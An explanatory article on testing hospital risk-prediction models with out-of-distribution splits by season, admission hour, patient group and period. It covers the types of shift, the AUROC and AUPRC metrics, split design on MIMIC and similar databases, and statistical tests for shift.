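# Out-of-distribution splits for hospital prediction models: testing robustness across seasons, hospital types, admission times and patient groups

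## What is an out-of-distribution split, and why test a hospital model with one?

Hospital prediction models use a patient's record to estimate the patient's risk of death, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or another bad outcome. Developers usually test a model on patients similar to those it learned from. An out-of-distribution split tests it on patients who differ from the training patients in a chosen way.

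A hospital might train a death-risk model on patients admitted by day and then use it at night as well. Among daytime admissions, a blood sample drawn at 2 am is usually a sign of trouble, because the patient was already settled on a ward and someone was worried enough to order a test. The model therefore learns to predict a higher risk for patients with a 2 am sample. It also raises the score of a patient who comes in at 1:30 am, even though her blood is drawn at 2 am only because she has just arrived.

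### What the model works from

According to *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), an electronic health record usually contains the patient's age and sex, administrative data, laboratory results, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, treatments such as ventilation or dialysis, drugs and doses, signals from bedside monitors, imaging reports and clinical notes. Staff enter all this to treat patients and bill for their care. The record therefore shows what happened and when, but not why, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) points out. Staff monitor sicker patients more often, and ward rounds influence when they order drugs. *Delay in reviewing test results prolongs hospital length of stay* found that most inpatient laboratory orders were placed between 6 am and noon.

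These habits carry a lot of information. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how well laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. A model can rely on such timing as long as the routine behind it doesn't change.

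A hospital prediction model uses a patient's record up to a given time to estimate the probability of an outcome. The model in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses 91 inputs to estimate the risk of death in hospital within the next two weeks. It makes its first prediction 24 hours after admission and a new one every 24 hours. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) made one prediction per admission from the first 24 hours of intensive-care records and excluded stays shorter than 30 hours. This left at least six hours between the end of the input data and the end of the stay, which helps keep traces of the outcome out of the inputs.

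### Why a random split misses the problem

The standard check is a random train-test split, in which the developer shuffles the patients, trains on perhaps 80% of them and tests on the other 20%. This catches a model that has memorised its training patients, but it cannot catch the 2 am problem. The held-out patients are daytime admissions too, so a sample taken at 2 am still suggests that something is wrong, and using that shortcut improves the test score. If the developer adds night arrivals to the shuffle, the result is a different model, trained partly on night patients, and its single overall score combines their results with everyone else's.

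*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which models with similar scores on an ordinary test set behaved differently once the test data changed. The models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network five times each, changing only the random numbers that start the training. On the ordinary test set, the 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a precision-recall measure. The researchers then moved the test records to a different time of day, and in a further test also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Scores fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random numbers reacted very differently, and the decisions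 they reversed were mostly for different patients or different times.

The ordinary test did not show which version relied most on the time stamps. However, the experiment provides only limited evidence about night admissions, because the researchers edited the times on existing records, and a patient who really arrives at 2 am differs in other ways too.

An out-of-distribution split divides data from real patients into two groups that differ in a chosen respect, such as the hour of admission. In this example, the model trains on daytime admissions (the **source population**), and the evaluator tests it on night admissions (the **target population**). The evaluator also keeps some daytime patients out of training and tests the model on them, which is the **in-distribution test**. The evaluator then compares the model's score on these daytime patients with its score on the night patients.

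A gap between the two does not prove that the model transfers poorly, because night patients may be harder to predict for any model. To check, the evaluator needs a **target-trained reference**, a second model trained and tested on night patients, which shows how well a model can predict outcomes for that group.

### What can change between source and target

X stands for everything on record about a patient at the moment of prediction, and Y stands for the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. P(X) describes how common each kind of patient is, P(Y) describes how common death is, and P(Y given X) is the risk of death among patients with the same record.

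Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y given X) stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients may become older on average, while an 80-year-old with a given set of results has the same risk as before. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, call this case-mix shift. Case mix is the make-up of a patient group by characteristics such as age, illness and severity. If a model had P(Y given X) exactly right, its predicted risks would stay just as accurate after the shift. Real models learn from limited samples and fit best for the kinds of patients common in the source data, which may not be the kinds common in the target data.

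Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes while P(X given Y), the way patients with and without the outcome look, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but it is more common. The true figure is probably above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

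**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y given X). *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a hospital whose staff intervene earlier and more aggressively, so that fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state. Another example is the 2 am blood sample, which is associated with a lower risk among new arrivals than among patients already on the ward.

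These types of shift overlap. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift also changes P(Y given X). During an epidemic, for example, a patient with a cough is more likely than usual to have pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease change by the same factor for every patient, so a single correction fixes all the predictions. Other forms of concept shift cannot be corrected this easily.

Pure covariate shift may also be uncommon. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests dropping the requirement that P(Y given X) stays fixed, because an unmeasured factor can influence both the recorded characteristics and the outcome. The reason a person comes to hospital at 2 am instead of waiting for morning could well be such a factor, so a split by hour of admission will tend to mix all three shifts.

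A **shift detector** is a statistical test for whether source and target data differ. It can often find a change without outcome data, but this does not show that the change is a **harmful shift**, meaning one that makes the predictions materially worse.

### How to score the model

An example with ten patients shows how the usual measures work. Two patients died, and the model had predicted risks of death of 60% and 30% for them. Eight survived, one with a predicted risk of 40% and the other seven with 10% each.

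**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. There are 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the model ranks 15 of them correctly. In the other pair, it gave the patient who died a score of 30% and the survivor 40%. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, compared with 0.5 expected from random guessing.

**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a model's precision across levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. Suppose two patients die. To catch the first death, the hospital flags one patient, so precision is 1. To catch both, it must flag three patients, so precision is 0.67. The AUPRC is the average of these two precisions, 0.83.

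**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted 30% risk of death will die. Ten patients are too few to check anything but the total. Their predicted risks add up to 2.0 deaths, and two of them died.

Now suppose the model moves to a ward with the same two deaths but ten times as many survivors. The patients who die and the patients who survive each look the same as before, so this is pure label shift.

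| | 10 patients | 82 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of death | 20% | 2.4% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Chance level of AUPRC | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Deaths expected from the model | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| Deaths observed | 2 | 2 |

AUROC does not change because it compares deaths with survivors in pairs, regardless of how many survivors there are. AUPRC drops because ten survivors now rank above the second death, so the hospital must flag twelve patients to identify two who die. Calibration also gets much worse. Moving from the larger ward to the smaller group, where deaths are more common, raises AUPRC even though the model has not improved.

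McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general relation. Let FPR(t) be the share of survivors who score above a cutoff t, and let t run over the scores of the patients who died. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − P(Y = 0) × average of [FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Only AUPRC depends on how often the outcome occurs. If the scores are random, survivors exceed any cutoff as often as patients in general do, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and AUPRC equals the frequency of death. This helps explain why, in the Toronto model of Subasri and colleagues, AUPRC was much higher for a diagnostic group made up mainly of palliative patients than for patients with circulatory disease (0.63 against 0.38), even though AUROC was lower (0.75 against 0.86).

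Opinion on AUPRC has changed. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that the ROC curve can mislead readers when the outcome is rare, as death in hospital usually is. McDermott and colleagues reject the broader claim that AUPRC is the better measure for rare outcomes, and show that using it to choose models can favour patient groups in which the outcome is more common. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls AUPRC inadvisable, recommends AUROC, and strongly recommends a calibration plot when a model is tested on external data.

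Raw AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, so it is generally a poor measure for comparing performance on source and target data unless the outcome is equally common in both. The kidney-injury study used a version that adjusts for outcome frequency. AUROC does not depend on outcome frequency, but it still varies with case mix.

### Subgroup reports, splits and external validation

Three quite different studies could all report an AUROC for night patients, and readers often confuse them.

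In subgroup reporting, the developer trains one model on patients admitted at all hours and breaks down the test results by hour of admission. The results show whether the model works as well for night patients as for others, which a hospital needs to know before using it. But the training data included many night patients, so the results don't show how well the model would work for kinds of patients missing from that data.

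An out-of-distribution split by admission time keeps all night patients out of training and tests the model on them. Few hospitals would build a model this way if they had night records. The split simulates a change the developer has no data on yet, and it tests whether what a model learns from one kind of patient carries over to another. A bad result does not mean that a model trained on patients from all hours will fail at night.

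External validation tests a finished model on patients from another hospital, region or period. This is closer to real use than a split within one dataset. But patients, equipment, coding and staff habits may all change at once, so if the score falls, it can be hard to tell which change caused the drop.

### From external validation to benchmarks

External validation began in medical statistics, and machine learning researchers later came to a similar concern separately. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe a long line of earlier work on distribution shift. Much of the more recent work relied on artificial changes, such as adding noise to photographs or recolouring handwritten digits. They warn that models robust to these changes may not be robust to shifts that arise in use.

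*WILDS*, a benchmark (a shared collection of datasets and tests) by Koh and colleagues, contains ten datasets with more natural shifts. In one of them, models are trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. *WILDS* also separates two problems that match the distinction above: "domain generalization", where the test groups are absent from training, and "subpopulation shift", where they are present in different proportions. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the benchmark shows that such drops occur but not how often.

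*BEDS-Bench* applied the approach to hospital records in 2021. Avati and colleagues combined intensive-care data from Boston with data from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, split them by age, sex and database, and trained models on each group in turn. The models generally did poorly on groups they had not been trained on, except when they were trained on one sex and tested on the other. Some groups, such as newborns and adults, were so different that nobody would expect a model trained on one to work on the other, and Avati and colleagues included them as a test of minimum safe behaviour. By 2025, Subasri and colleagues were basing their splits on events and differences that a hospital might actually face, such as a pandemic or a change of laboratory test.

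## How are the source and target patients chosen?

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts, 24 hours after a patient arrives, whether that patient will die during the stay. The hospital's records run from June 2013 to May 2019 and cover 240,000 admissions of 150,000 people. To find out how the model would perform in a winter unlike anything in its training data, an evaluator trains a version of it on summer patients only and tests it on winter patients. Several things besides the season can raise or lower the winter score, and most of the design work goes into ruling them out.

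### Choosing a difference

The evaluator first chooses a difference between the source and target patients that will occur in use and could plausibly harm the predictions. The change from summer to winter is one example, because it happens every year and brings flu. A model trained on summer patients might misinterpret fever and low oxygen levels in flu patients. Staff on crowded winter wards might also take blood samples later than in summer, which would disrupt any pattern the model had learned from their timing.

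Splitting patients by odd and even record numbers is a useful check because nobody would expect a model to do worse on one of these groups. If the score falls by 0.01 between them, a fall of 0.01 between summer and winter is little evidence that the season affects the model.

The evaluator should write down the reason for the split before looking at any results. Someone who tries twenty splits and reports the worst will probably find a drop in performance by chance alone.

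*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark in which models train on earlier data and are tested on later data. Two of its six tasks use hospital records, one to predict death in hospital and the other to predict readmission within 15 days. For each dataset, the researchers considered dividing dates that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, and deliberately chose the one with the largest gap between test scores on earlier and later data. This suits a benchmark meant to challenge new methods, but it makes the gap a pessimistic estimate of what a hospital should expect. The effect on the hospital tasks is probably modest, because their records came in four three-year blocks, which left only two dates to choose from.

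### Drawing the boundary

The boundary between source and target patients should depend only on information that exists when the model makes its prediction. The date of arrival meets this condition, but a diagnosis code usually doesn't. In MIMIC-IV, a widely used public database from a Boston hospital, trained staff assign the codes after reviewing signed notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The codes also have no time stamps within a stay (*A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies*), so a researcher cannot tell from them whether a patient arrived with an infection or caught it on the ward.

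If the target population is patients with a flu code, the outcome partly determines who is included, because patients who die before anyone tests them for flu are left out. A positive flu test in the first 24 hours would be a safer criterion.

Coding systems also change over time. *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*, a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, excluded MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2013 because their records did not consistently have codes from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). Splitting MIMIC-IV patients by ICD-10 code would therefore partly split them by year.

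The evaluator then has to decide whether to include spring and autumn patients. *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* defines summer as June to August and winter as December to February, and the same definitions work here. Leaving out the other months sharpens the contrast between the two groups, but it removes about half of the hospital's records and restricts the result to the two extreme seasons. It also makes small date errors less harmful, because a late-February patient wrongly dated to March drops out of the study instead of ending up in the summer group.

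A compromise is to keep the spring and autumn patients out of training but test the model on them separately. If winter conditions are the problem, the score should fall somewhat in autumn and further in winter.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Many patients are admitted more than once, so the same person can appear in both the source and target data. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, count 546,028 hospital stays for 223,452 people, or about 2.4 each. If a woman with heart failure comes in every July and every January, a model trained on her July stay may recognise her combination of age, drugs and laboratory results in January, making the winter test look easier than it should. If the evaluator holds out admissions rather than people for the in-distribution test, the model may also have trained on some of the summer test patients, which raises the summer score and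 exaggerates the drop from summer to winter.

All of a person's admissions should therefore be on the same side of every split. The simplest way to do this is to keep only each person's first admission, as Avati and colleagues did. This leaves the invented hospital with 150,000 admissions, including 35,000 in summer and 40,000 in winter. However, the test then no longer covers returning patients, who are often the sickest. To include them, an evaluator can randomly assign each person to one season and discard that person's stays in the other.

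**Calendar years.** Hospitals change their practices over the years, and the effects of these changes can be mistaken for seasonal ones. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) showed that evaluations on MIMIC data can mislead when researchers ignore the year of care. For example, staff at the Boston hospital started scanning a barcode for each dose of medicine between 2014 and 2016, which added a new source of drug data to the records. If most summer patients came from before such a change and most winter patients from after it, the split would test the model on a change in record-keeping as well as a change in season.

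The evaluator should draw summer and winter patients in the same proportions from each year, counting December with the following January and February. It is best to do this after removing repeat admissions, because the remaining first admissions cluster in the early years of a dataset. Many patients admitted in later years already have an earlier admission in the data.

**Training-set size.** The evaluator sets aside a fifth of each group for testing, which leaves 28,000 summer patients and 32,000 winter patients for training. A model trained on more patients will usually do better, so the winter-trained model would have an unfair advantage. To prevent this, Avati and colleagues randomly cut every training set to the size of the smallest one being compared. Here, the evaluator discards 4,000 winter patients at random.

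Training sets with equal numbers of patients can contain different numbers of deaths. If 4% of summer patients and 5% of winter patients die, two training sets of 28,000 patients contain 1,120 and 1,400 deaths. The evaluator should report both death counts, because much of what a model learns about a rare outcome comes from the few patients who had it.

**Scaling.** Many models use measurements that the developer has rescaled by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the average breathing rate is 18 breaths a minute in summer and 20 in winter, with a standard deviation of 4 in both seasons, and a winter patient takes 24 breaths a minute.

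| | Calculation | Value the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled with summer figures | (24 − 18) / 4 | 1.5 |
| Scaled with winter figures | (24 − 20) / 4 | 1.0 |

With winter figures, the model receives the same value for this patient as for a summer patient taking 22 breaths a minute. The scaling removes the rise in average breathing rate, one of the changes the evaluator wanted to test. A hospital facing its first winter with the model also would not have the winter figures yet. The evaluator should use summer data to scale values, fill in missing ones and choose the model's settings.

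Separate scaling can be the right choice. If a new laboratory machine reads two units too high for every patient, scaling its results separately corrects the error. But this adapts the model to new data, and the evaluator should report it as adaptation.

The winter test group has 8,000 patients, about 400 of whom die. A narrower target population, such as flu patients arriving on winter nights, might include only a dozen deaths, too few for a useful comparison. Avati and colleagues decided against splitting patients by race because several groups had too few patients.

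### How much winter data to allow in training

The design so far excludes all winter patients from training, which is harsher than most real deployments. A hospital with six years of records would normally train on all of them. The only winter missing from the training data would be the next one, which might bring a new strain of flu or a staff shortage.

Summer-only training resembles some real situations. A hospital might launch a model after collecting only a few months of data, or buy one developed without data from patients like its own. For a hospital with full-year records, a bad result on the all-or-nothing split shows that the model needs winter data, which the hospital already has. A good result is encouraging but does not guarantee that the model will perform well next winter, because an unusual winter could differ from past ones in ways this split does not test.

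A graded split is more informative than a single split because it shows how performance changes with the share of winter patients in the training data. The evaluator trains a series of models, raising that share each time, and tests them all on the same 8,000 winter patients.

| Winter share of training data | Summer patients | Winter patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 26,600 | 1,400 |
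| 10% | 25,200 | 2,800 |
| 25% | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 14,000 | 14,000 |

The total stays at 28,000, so winter patients replace summer patients. If the evaluator added winter patients without removing summer patients, any improvement could come just from having more data.

If the score rises sharply between 0% and 5% and then levels off, the model needed only a few winter patients, and an ordinary full-year training set would probably supply enough. A steady rise up to 50% suggests that winter patients need their own model, or at least much more weight in training. If the score barely moves, extra winter data would not help, either because the summer model already does about as well as any model could or because winter patients are hard to predict.

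The graded design takes more work because each row requires several models, trained on different random draws of patients. With only one draw, a lucky result at 5% could look like a real improvement.

### What to compare the winter score with

Suppose the summer-trained model has an AUROC of 0.80 on 8,000 winter patients. The evaluator compares this with two other AUROCs. The first is the same model's AUROC on the in-distribution test, which uses the 7,000 summer patients kept out of training. The second is the AUROC of the target-trained reference, a model of the same type trained on 28,000 winter patients and tested on the same 8,000.

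The second comparison can require many target patients, and a hospital usually has far fewer of them than source patients, especially when the target population is a small group or a recent period. A **mixed split** needs fewer target patients. The evaluator trains one model on a mixture of source and target patients and tests it on target patients only, as in the lower rows of the graded table. If this model does well on winter patients, their outcomes are not too hard to predict. The mixed model has to fit both seasons, so it may do slightly worse than a model trained on winter patients alone.

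In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues trained an ordinary model on MIMIC-IV admissions from 2008 to 2013. For the mixed split, they trained a model on data from all years, 2008 to 2019. They tested both models on the same admissions from 2014 to 2019.

| | Earlier years, held-out patients | Later years, ordinary model | Later years, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.910 |
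| Readmission within 15 days (accuracy) | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |

Yao and colleagues concluded that harder test examples did not cause the drops on any of their tasks. The death results fit this conclusion, since adding later patients to the training data fully restored the score. The readmission results do not fit it, because the mixed model did worse on later patients than the model that had never seen any. A lack of later patients in training therefore cannot easily explain the fall from 73.0% to 61.3%. Later readmissions may have been harder to predict. Accuracy also depends on how common readmission is, and Yao and colleagues report that outcome frequencies changed over time.

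Even the death results need some caution. The ordinary model's score varied a lot across three training runs (standard deviation 0.09). Its inputs were diagnosis and treatment codes, which staff assign after reviewing the notes, so the task is closer to identifying a death from the records than to predicting one. American hospitals also switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in 2015, so part of the fall may come from the change in codes.

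The description of the mixed split also leaves it unclear whether the training data included some of the test admissions. The later-year test set contained all 124,907 admissions from those years, and the benchmark's standard training portion for the same years contained 99,922. If the mixed model was trained on that portion, 80% of its test cases were also in its training data. Evaluators who use a mixed split should set the test patients aside first and build the mixture from the rest.

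### Separating harder patients from poor transfer

The three scores fit together in a simple identity. Write S→T for the score of a model trained on source patients and tested on target patients, and use the same notation for the others. Then:

(S→T − S→S) = (T→T − S→S) + (S→T − T→T)

The left side is the change in the model's score when it is tested on target patients instead of source patients. The first term on the right compares how well each group's own model predicts that group, so it is negative when the target patients are harder to predict. The second term compares two models on the same target patients, so it shows how much the score drops from training on source patients instead of target patients. The identity is always true because T→T is added once and subtracted once.

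Suppose the invented hospital finds that S→S is 0.86, S→T is 0.80 and T→T is 0.81:

(0.80 − 0.86) = (0.81 − 0.86) + (0.80 − 0.81)

−0.06 = −0.05 − 0.01

The score falls by 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from winter patients being harder to predict and only 0.01 from the model having trained on summer patients, so retraining on winter patients would recover very little. The hospital might do better to look for new inputs, such as a rapid flu test, that make winter patients easier to predict.

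Running the split in the other direction provides a check. Suppose a model trained on winter patients has an AUROC of 0.85 on summer patients, 0.04 higher than on winter patients. The identity splits this change into a gain of 0.05, because summer patients are easier to predict, and a loss of 0.01 from transfer. Swapping source and target reverses the sign of the patient-difficulty term but keeps its size, so adding the changes in the two directions cancels it. The sum here is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02, which is the total loss from transfer in both directions.

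Transfer losses need not be equal in the two directions. In the tests by Avati and colleagues, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gave these AUROCs for death in hospital:

| | Tested on adults | Tested on newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 0.706 | 0.935 |
| Trained on newborns | 0.562 | 0.790 |

On newborns, the model trained on adults beat the model trained on newborns by 0.145. But the model trained on newborns did little better than chance on adults. An evaluator who tested only transfer from adults to newborns might conclude that age makes no difference to the model.

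These results also show that the target-trained reference is not an upper limit. Only about 0.5% of the newborns died, so the model trained on them had very few deaths to learn from, even though Avati and colleagues had matched the number of training patients. The small number of deaths also makes the newborn scores uncertain. When S→T is higher than T→T, the evaluator should suspect a weak reference before concluding that the source patients make better training data.

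The identity doesn't explain why winter patients are harder to predict. The cause could be covariate shift, concept shift or both, and separating them requires a statistical correction for case mix.

### What the public databases allow

A hospital can split its own records in almost any way. Researchers who use public databases have fewer options because the publishers change the dates to protect patients' privacy, usually by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This keeps the time between two blood tests correct but hides the real date, and may also hide the season or weekday.

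MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, can be split by season, weekday and hour. According to MIMIC's *Time types*, the date shift preserves all three but removes the year. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes the season as approximate, which is another reason to leave out the months between summer and winter.

Faust, Feldman and Chawla (2019), in *Examining the weekend effect across ICU performance metrics*, used MIMIC-III to compare the care of weekend and weekday patients. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Caution should be taken when using electronic health record database*, objected that real weekdays cannot be recovered from the database's shifted dates unless each shift was a whole number of weeks. According to the documentation, the shifts preserved the day of the week, which answers the objection. The database also omits the true years, which is a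 bigger problem. Faust and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check whether older records had distorted their results. Seasonal splits on the standard version of MIMIC-III have the same problem, because researchers cannot balance the seasons by year.

MIMIC-IV has nearly the opposite strengths. It places patients in three-year groups from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022, so researchers can split by period. Johnson and colleagues describe the date shift as a random number of days, which leaves the hour intact. But *Patient identifiers*, a MIMIC-IV documentation page, doesn't mention preserving the weekday or season, and a random number of days would normally change at least the weekday.

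Scrambled dates are dangerous because they can make a model look robust to changes it was never tested on. If the "winter" and "summer" groups are both random mixtures of the whole year, any model will appear to transfer perfectly between them. *The weekend effect on 28-day mortality in septic patients* found no significant weekend effect in MIMIC-IV, which may well be correct, but scrambled weekdays would produce the same result. A simple check is to count planned operations by weekday and flu cases by month. If planned operations are as common on Sundays as on Tuesdays, the weekdays are probably not real.

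eICU is the natural choice for splits between hospitals, with 200,859 stays across 208 American hospitals, according to Johnson and colleagues. Both MIMIC databases come from a single hospital and cannot support such a split. Before trying a split by season, weekday or hour in eICU, an evaluator should confirm that the necessary dates and times are available.

Two smaller intensive-care databases, PIC from a Chinese children's hospital and an extended version of HiRID from Bern, Switzerland, preserve more calendar information. *RMS* describes the date shift used in the extended HiRID.

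| Database | Season | Weekday | Hour | Year | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Approximate | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| MIMIC-IV | Not documented | Not documented | Yes | Three-year groups | 1 |
| eICU | Confirm first | Confirm first | Confirm first | Confirm first | 208 |
| PIC | Approximate | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| HiRID, extended | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2008–2018 or 2018–2019 | 1 |

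The way a database records times and ages can spoil a split even when the database appears to support it. In both MIMIC databases, columns that record only a date show the time as 00:00:00, so using one to separate day from night would put every patient in the night group. MIMIC-III also lists patients over 89 as 300 years old at their first admission, which would distort the average age used for scaling.

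In MIMIC-IV, each patient has only one reference year. Suppose a patient's reference year is 2158, which stands for some year from 2011 to 2013. An admission dated 2160 then took place between 2013 and 2015, so it could belong to either of two three-year groups. An evaluator splitting by period should leave such admissions out.

Date shifting also prevents researchers from training a model on quiet days and testing it on crowded ones, a split that hospitals would find useful. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* notes that moving each patient's dates by a different amount makes it hard to study what happens on busy days. Two patients who appear to share a ward on the same date in MIMIC may have been there years apart, so a researcher cannot work out how full the hospital was. Creating this split requires a hospital's original records.

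## How does an evaluator decide that a shift is harmful?

After selecting the summer and winter patients, the evaluator can check whether the two groups differ and whether the model's predictions are worse for the winter group. Either can be true without the other. Winter patients might be a year older on average, yet the model might predict their outcomes just as well. Or they might have the same records as summer patients but die more often because a staff shortage delays their treatment, so the model would underestimate their risk.

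Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a separate statistical test for each question. With M for the model's performance and τ for the largest acceptable loss, the tests look for evidence of the following:

Difference: P(source) ≠ P(target)

Harm: M(source) − M(target) > τ

The value of τ should reflect what size of drop matters clinically, so no formula can supply it.

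In a split of old records, the evaluator knows which patients died and can test for harm directly. A hospital using the model doesn't have those outcomes yet. The Toronto model predicts death within two weeks, so the hospital must wait that long to fully check each day's predictions, and longer to collect a useful sample because deaths are rare. Subasri and colleagues argue that this makes it impractical to wait for a visible decline before updating a model, and they test for differences without using outcomes. An evaluator can run such a detector on a split to see whether it would have raised an alarm in use, then check against the known outcomes whether the alarm was justified.

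Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without outcomes. Label shift can also trigger an alarm, because a rise in sick patients changes the mix of records, but the records alone do not show which kind of shift occurred. In the staff-shortage example, the records do not change at all, so no label-free detector will detect the shift, however many patients it has.

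### Reducing each patient to one number

Comparing whole records is hard because they contain many inputs. If an evaluator tests each of the Toronto model's 91 inputs separately at the usual 5% level, four or five will appear to differ even between identical groups. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. An input then counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.00055, so the evaluator can miss small changes spread over many inputs.

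Lipton and colleagues avoid this with black box shift estimation, which compares only the model's predictions. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients who die and 10% of survivors. Under label shift these rates stay the same in winter, because patients with each outcome look as they did before. If a share d of winter patients die, then:

share flagged = 0.80 × d + 0.10 × (1 − d)

At the summer death rate of 4%, the model flags 12.8% of patients. If it flags 13.5% in winter, the estimated winter death rate d is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. The hospital can calculate this without knowing which patients died. The method fails if the model flags patients who die and patients who survive at the same rate, because the share flagged then stays the same whatever the death rate.

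This reasoning assumes label shift. The share flagged could also rise because winter patients are older or because a laboratory machine reads too high. In either case, the detector would still raise an alarm, but the estimated death rate would be wrong.

### Comparing the two sets of predictions

The evaluator now has one predicted risk per patient and needs a test of whether the summer and winter predictions differ. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Write F(z) for the share of patients with a predicted risk of z or less. Then:

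D = the largest value of |F_summer(z) − F_winter(z)| over all z

If 70% of summer patients and 64% of winter patients have a predicted risk of 5% or less, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap, D is 0.06. With 100 patients per group, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 in about one comparison in twenty, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. With the hospital's 7,000 summer and 8,000 winter test patients, the 0.19 threshold drops to 0.02, and 0.06 is strong evidence of a difference.

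Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares patients in pairs. It needs a measure of similarity, such as k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / σ), which is 1 for two identical predictions and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast similarity falls. Then:

MMD² = average k within summer + average k within winter − 2 × average k between summer and winter

If the average similarity is 0.80 for pairs within one season, 0.78 within the other and 0.75 between the two, MMD² is 0.08. If the groups had the same distribution, pairs from different seasons would be as similar as pairs from the same season, and MMD² would be close to 0. To judge whether 0.08 is large, the evaluator shuffles the season labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least that high. MMD also works on several numbers per patient at once. Subasri and colleagues combined it with the model's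 output in their detector.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such combinations on two collections of small images. They altered the images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of changes that each of three methods detected. The first two used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. The third trained a classifier to tell source images from target images and checked whether it did better than chance.

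| Target images | Model's output | Raw inputs | Source-or-target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Testing the model's output worked best overall, even for changes that were not label shift. But some of the differences these tests detected were harmless. A model trained on photographs of objects from one side did just as well on photographs from the other side, although the test clearly separated the two sets. The tests also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but this made no real difference to accuracy.

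Rabanser and colleagues also suggested a way to check whether a shift is harmful. The evaluator takes the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target data, obtains their true labels and measures the model's accuracy on them. This needs far fewer labels than labelling every case. It suits X-rays, which an expert can label on request, better than predictions of death, where the evaluator has to wait for the outcome.

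### Why significance is not harm

The result of a significance test depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the difference. Suppose winter patients are one year older on average and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years. The difference is then 0.05 standard deviations. With n patients in each group, the test statistic is z = 0.05 / √(2/n), and values above about 2 count as significant.

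| Patients per group | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.54 | 0.0004 |

The patients are one year older in every row. In a large hospital's data, almost any two groups of patients will show a statistically significant difference, including many pairs that the model handles equally well.

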